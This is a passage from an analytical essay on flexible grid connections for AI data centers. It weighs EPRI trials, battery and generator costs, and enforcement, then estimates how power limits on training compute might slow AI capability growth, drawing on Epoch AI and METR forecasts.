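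Williams and colleagues also moved work between data centers. They limited power to a cluster in Virginia for three hours while software sent some of its requests to an identical cluster in Chicago. Users in Virginia would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first word of an answer. The paper calls the requests "live inference traffic", but a benchmarking tool generated them.

These are good results for small clusters, but a gigawatt site is about 7,700 times the size of the London cluster. The teams measured chips and racks, so the trials provide little evidence of how a whole building's cooling would respond. A 30% cut at a gigawatt site would also remove 300 megawatts of demand in 40 seconds, and the grid operator would have to manage that change as well as the original emergency.

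The mix of jobs matters even more. The software protected urgent work by slowing less urgent work. If a company uses most of a site to train one model, there may be little else to slow, so the training run itself would have to slow down. In Phoenix, jobs that trained models from scratch slowed more under moderate power limits than the other jobs did. A frontier training run could still slow down for a few hours, but neither trial tested one.

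### A few lost hours or two lost years

Liebreich objects to slowing the computing, but not to using batteries or backup generators. He argued that a gigawatt data center costs about $60 billion and "there's always another task waiting". Mansoor replied that an owner might accept slowing down "a bit five times a year" in order to open in three years instead of five.

He didn't say how long or deep those five cuts would be. Suppose that each lasts six hours and reduces power by 25%, as in Phoenix, and that computing falls in proportion. The data center would lose the equivalent of 7.5 hours of full operation a year, or less than 0.1%. Opening two years earlier would gain it about 17,500 hours. With 200 hours of such cuts a year, it would lose the equivalent of 50 hours. If the cuts covered 30% of the year, the threshold for class E, it would lose 657 hours a year, and the losses would take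 more than 26 years to equal the hours gained by opening early.

This somewhat overstates the gain. Chips last about five years no matter when they start running, and a developer who has to wait can buy better ones later. The actual gain is revenue two years earlier, and perhaps a lead over a competitor. For companies spending as quickly as the hyperscalers, that is still worth far more than 7.5 hours.

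They may not even have to lose those hours. To cover a 25% cut for six hours, a gigawatt site would need 1.5 gigawatt-hours of batteries. At an assumed $300 per kilowatt-hour, these would cost $450 million, less than 1% of Liebreich's figure of $60 billion. He is right that nobody wants to idle such expensive chips, but batteries could keep them running on a flexible connection.

Mansoor's promise of two years is the weaker part of his argument. The Phoenix and London trials took place in data centers that already had power, so they couldn't show that flexibility gets anyone connected sooner. EPRI itself says only that its classification "may shorten" the wait.

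His British example also needs more than small cuts. He says that if the grid can take 2 GW of inflexible data centers now, it may be able to take 6 GW that offer just six hours of flexibility a year. EPRI is still studying the question with the British grid. If the problem is a lack of power plants, the data centers would have to cut their use from 6 GW to 2 GW in the worst hour. Other demand would also have to be 4 GW lower in the seventh-busiest hour of the year than in the busiest, a difference equal to a tenth of Britain's average demand. That seems unlikely, because cold winter evenings tend to come several in a row. The example makes more sense for a place where lines are overloaded only when another line fails.

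### Where flexibility isn't enough

Flexibility helps only if the local grid has room most of the time. If the nearest line can't carry a data center's load on an ordinary afternoon, cutting back on the hottest afternoons won't help. A flexible data center also needs its own substation, with the same scarce transformers and breakers that an inflexible customer would need.

Long shortages are a problem too. Mansoor asked Liebreich who would pay for power that society needs "for eight days once in four years". He was talking about grids with a lot of wind and solar, but the question also applies to data centers. Mansoor's 80 hours of generator fuel would run out after a little more than three days, and a six-hour battery would run out on the first day. If PJM is as short of power plants in the early 2030s as some analysts expect, flexible data centers there could face far more than five cuts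 a year. Each new data center that connects also uses some of the grid's spare capacity, so the grid comes under strain more often.

Grid operators also need a way to enforce the cuts. If an owner has to earn back $60 billion in five years, each megawatt-hour of lost computing costs about $1,370, while wholesale electricity usually sells for well under $100. A small fine wouldn't stop the owner from running through a shortage, so the operator needs either very large penalties or a switch it controls. Texas has required the switch for emergencies, but because FERC rejected PJM's plan, it is less clear who can impose such cuts elsewhere. Flex MOSAIC doesn't settle this because it is a voluntary classification.

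Backup generators avoid the lost computing but pollute the air nearby. If 100 GW of data centers met a 25% cut with diesel, 25 GW of generators might start on the same hot afternoons, when smog is often at its worst. Mansoor wants to run them on hydrogenated vegetable oil, which he calls "chicken fat from McDonald's". EPRI's *Thought Leadership* page lists a field test of such fuel. The fuel can reduce net carbon emissions, but the engines still produce nitrogen oxides. Mansoor considers generators the easiest method, but their pollution could add to the local opposition that worries him most.

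## What limited power would mean for forecasts of AI progress

Mansoor's forecasts are relevant to AI progress only if less power means less computing and less computing means weaker models. He asserts that power limits computing, and EPRI has published numbers on that limit. Evidence on how computing affects capability has to come from the people who build and test AI models.

### From power to training compute

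EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) is a forecast that Epoch AI wrote under contract. It concerns frontier training runs, the largest of their time, and their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model. Training compute had grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018, but the power needed had only a little more than doubled each year, because chips became more efficient and runs lasted longer. Epoch AI put this into a formula:

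Growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in hardware efficiency × growth in run length)

For the years to 2030, it assumed that compute would keep growing by a factor of 4.2 a year and that efficiency would improve by 33 to 52% a year. The lower figure averages two estimates of past improvement. The higher one adds a doubling over five years as developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but take less energy to calculate with. Training runs would get 10 to 20% longer each year, a slower increase than before. They already take about 100 days, and a run of more than 14 or 15 months would produce a worse model than one that started later with better chips and methods. With the middle values for efficiency and run length, power would grow by a factor of 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6, each year.

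A run that needed about 100 megawatts in early 2025 would therefore need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Total AI capacity in the United States would go from 5 GW to more than 50 GW.

So far, total capacity has grown at least as fast as EPRI forecast. EPRI started from 10 GW worldwide in 2025 and expected growth of 60 to 70% a year, which would give 16 or 17 GW a year later. Roughly 30 GW of chips had been sold by the end of 2025. Under the rough assumptions in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), 60 to 80% of them were running, which would be 18 to 24 GW.

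The largest sites are also roughly on schedule. Companies planned gigawatt sites for 2026 or 2027, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, describes the largest as approaching that size. (Shah's figure of 1.1 GW for Amazon's Indiana campus may include buildings that weren't yet running.) But individual projects have slipped. At Abilene, Epoch AI counted only 0.3 GW of the planned 1.2 GW in operation in April.

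The training runs themselves are harder to check. Epoch AI says that training compute has grown fivefold each year since 2020, but it has little data on the leading companies' models since early 2025. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. EPRI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 took about 4 × 10²⁶ in early 2025, so a run that kept to the trend would have passed 10²⁷ by early 2026.

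Grok 3 trained in a data center that drew about 150 megawatts. With the same chips and training time, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need less than 40 megawatts, so a one-gigawatt campus could train more than 25 such models at once. Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, that the largest Claude models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

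### If power grew more slowly

The formula can also give the training compute a developer could still use with limited power. The table starts from a 100-megawatt run in 2025 and uses the same middle values for efficiency and run length. The last column compares each result with growth of 4.2 times a year.

| Growth in power per run | Power after five years | Increase in training compute | Years behind the trend |
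|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 GW | 12 times | 3.3 |
| 1.3 times a year | 0.4 GW | 43 times | 2.4 |
| 1.6 times a year | 1 GW | 116 times | 1.7 |
| 2.6 times a year | 11 GW | 1,300 times | 0 |

Even with no extra power, a developer could use 12 times as much compute after five years by replacing its chips and making each run twice as long. On the old trend, that increase would have taken 20 months.

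If the largest runs kept a constant share of American AI power while the total rose from 5 to 50 GW, their power would grow 1.6 times a year. Mansoor's 100 GW by 2032 implies slightly slower growth, nearly 1.5 times a year from the same starting point. So even if he wins his bet, training compute can stay on its old trend only if the largest runs take a growing share of the power. On that trend, a single run's share of US AI capacity would rise from 2% in 2025 to more than 20% in 2030.

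EPRI warns that the factors in the formula affect one another. A developer short of power would have more reason to buy efficient chips and extend its runs, so the estimate of 12 times more compute could be too low. But it could also be too high, because developers can switch to 8-bit numbers only once. Without that switch, flat power allows about 8 times more compute. The developer would also have to keep buying new chips for the same building.

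The forecast doesn't model in detail how much power utilities can supply, either. EPRI says it isn't clear that a 10 GW training run will be feasible by 2030.

### Training one model at several sites

A developer that can't get a gigawatt in one place may be able to get 250 megawatts at each of four sites. The sites then have to exchange updates often enough to keep working on the same version of the model. Google has already trained its Gemini models across data centers in more than one metropolitan area, and it has reportedly linked clusters 15 to 50 miles apart. EPRI thinks sites thousands of miles apart could stay synchronized in principle, although longer delays make training less efficient and the links need a lot of fiber-optic cable.

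How much spreading a run across sites helps depends on how far apart they are. Two sites 15 miles apart can avoid one overloaded substation, but they may share a utility. If a whole region such as PJM is short of power plants, some of the sites have to be outside it. Spreading a run out works well against the local delays that Mansoor describes, but it does little about a national shortage because the run still needs the same total power.

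### Whether power will be the limit

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether chip production, power or training data would stop the growth of training runs. According to EPRI, Epoch AI concluded that companies could keep quadrupling training compute every year through 2030, but might run into limits soon afterwards.

Others think power is already the limit. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* that waits for power in northern Virginia are as long as seven years, and that hyperscalers can't get enough electricity to run the chips they already own. IFP, another think tank, calls new power capacity the main technological barrier to building 5 GW clusters in the United States within five years. It favors on-site generation as the solution.

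These accounts are hard to reconcile with how fast the leading companies have grown. OpenAI's data center capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, from 0.2 GW to 1.9 GW, and the company expects to have more than 10 GW in 2027. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install new hardware, and by late that year it took weeks. A company without powered space for its chips wouldn't report that, though CoreWeave is only one supplier.

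The leading companies can also take power from others, so a shortage would hit smaller customers first. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's first Memphis data center, which already had its electricity, and part of the second.

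OpenAI and Anthropic can't expand their compute faster than the rest of the industry for long. Suppose that together they have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples. They would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling every year from then on would require investment to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Money could easily run out before electricity does. Epoch AI still sees "no reason to expect a progress 'wall'", because companies would keep adding chips, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could train new models with the compute they had.

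### From compute to capability

A model trained with less compute can be just as capable if its developer uses better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress, also called algorithmic progress, by how much less compute a model needs to reach the same capability. If better methods halve the compute required, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the power, or a better one with the same power.

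Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Some of his evidence comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining, yet scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index. The improvement came mostly from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practice tasks and are rewarded for good results. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with far more compute than its earlier models, predicted text better than any of the three but scored only 137. These scores show that a bigger pretraining run was not the only way to make progress, though reinforcement learning also needs compute.

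Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. An older one, based on models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the factor at about six, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) puts it at 16 to 60. The last estimate measures how quickly models that use less compute catch up with a level that others have already reached, which may be easier than advancing the frontier.

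These rates allow a rough estimate of how much a power shortage would slow AI progress. One measure of progress is the time horizon used by METR, an organization that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have reached 27 hours.

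Suppose that this pace reflects training compute growing 4.2 times a year and algorithms improving sixfold a year, or about 25 times combined. With flat power, compute would grow only 1.6 times a year, and the combined figure would fall to about 10. Doubling times depend on the logarithm of that figure, which would be about 70% of its old value, so time horizons would double every 5.1 months. The table also gives a harsher case in which algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute.

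| Growth in power per run | Doubling time if algorithms improve as before | Doubling time if algorithmic progress slows too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 months | 10.5 months |
| 1.3 times a year | 4.6 months | 6.9 months |
| 1.6 times a year | 4.2 months | 5.4 months |
| 2.6 times a year | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

At the current pace, models would go from 27 hours to a working month of about 167 hours in a little over nine months. With flat power, it would take 13 months if algorithms kept improving as before, and 28 months if their improvement slowed too. Flat power is far more pessimistic than anything Mansoor predicts. If power grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, close to his forecast, it would take 11 to 14 months.

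These are illustrations, and the assumption about compute is especially doubtful. If Anthropic's training runs have grown much more slowly than 4.2 times a year, as Kaplan's disclosure suggests, then larger runs explain less of the recent progress, and limiting their size would slow progress less. A more important question is whether algorithms would keep improving at the same rate when power is short.

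### Experiments and users need power too

Some new methods help only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. If power limited the size of runs, developers would miss some of those gains. Davidson, who is asking whether AI could improve rapidly through software alone, guesses that the effect is small. It should be even smaller in a power shortage, because the largest runs would keep growing.

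Experiments are a more serious problem, because researchers have to test ideas on chips and most ideas fail. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though Anthropic's finished models took less of it than outsiders had thought. A typical Claude training run used under 40 megawatts, which would be less than 3% of the 1.4 GW that OpenAI believed Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Most of the rest presumably went to experiments and to serving users, so a shortage would probably affect those before it limited the final training runs.

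Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labor to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45. Doubling both doubles progress, but doubling labor alone raises it by only 46%, and halving compute alone slows it by about 27%. If these exponents are roughly right, a power shortage would slow algorithmic progress without stopping it, and the outcome would fall somewhere between the two cases in the table.

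Recent evidence from Anthropic fits this only partly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI, but Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the extra compute a company would give to more productive researchers. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

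Using AI systems to do the research also takes power. These systems run on the same kinds of chips as the experiments, so a company short of electricity would have to divide it between the two.

A company with limited power would also have to share it with customers. In 2024, OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on compute for training, $2 billion on inference and $1 billion on research, according to figures that EPRI cites. If demand from users grows while power doesn't, a company can take compute away from training and research, limit how much customers use, or raise prices. The hourly price of renting an AI chip already rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic buying up capacity. A power shortage could raise it further, making AI more expensive to use even if the best models kept improving on schedule.
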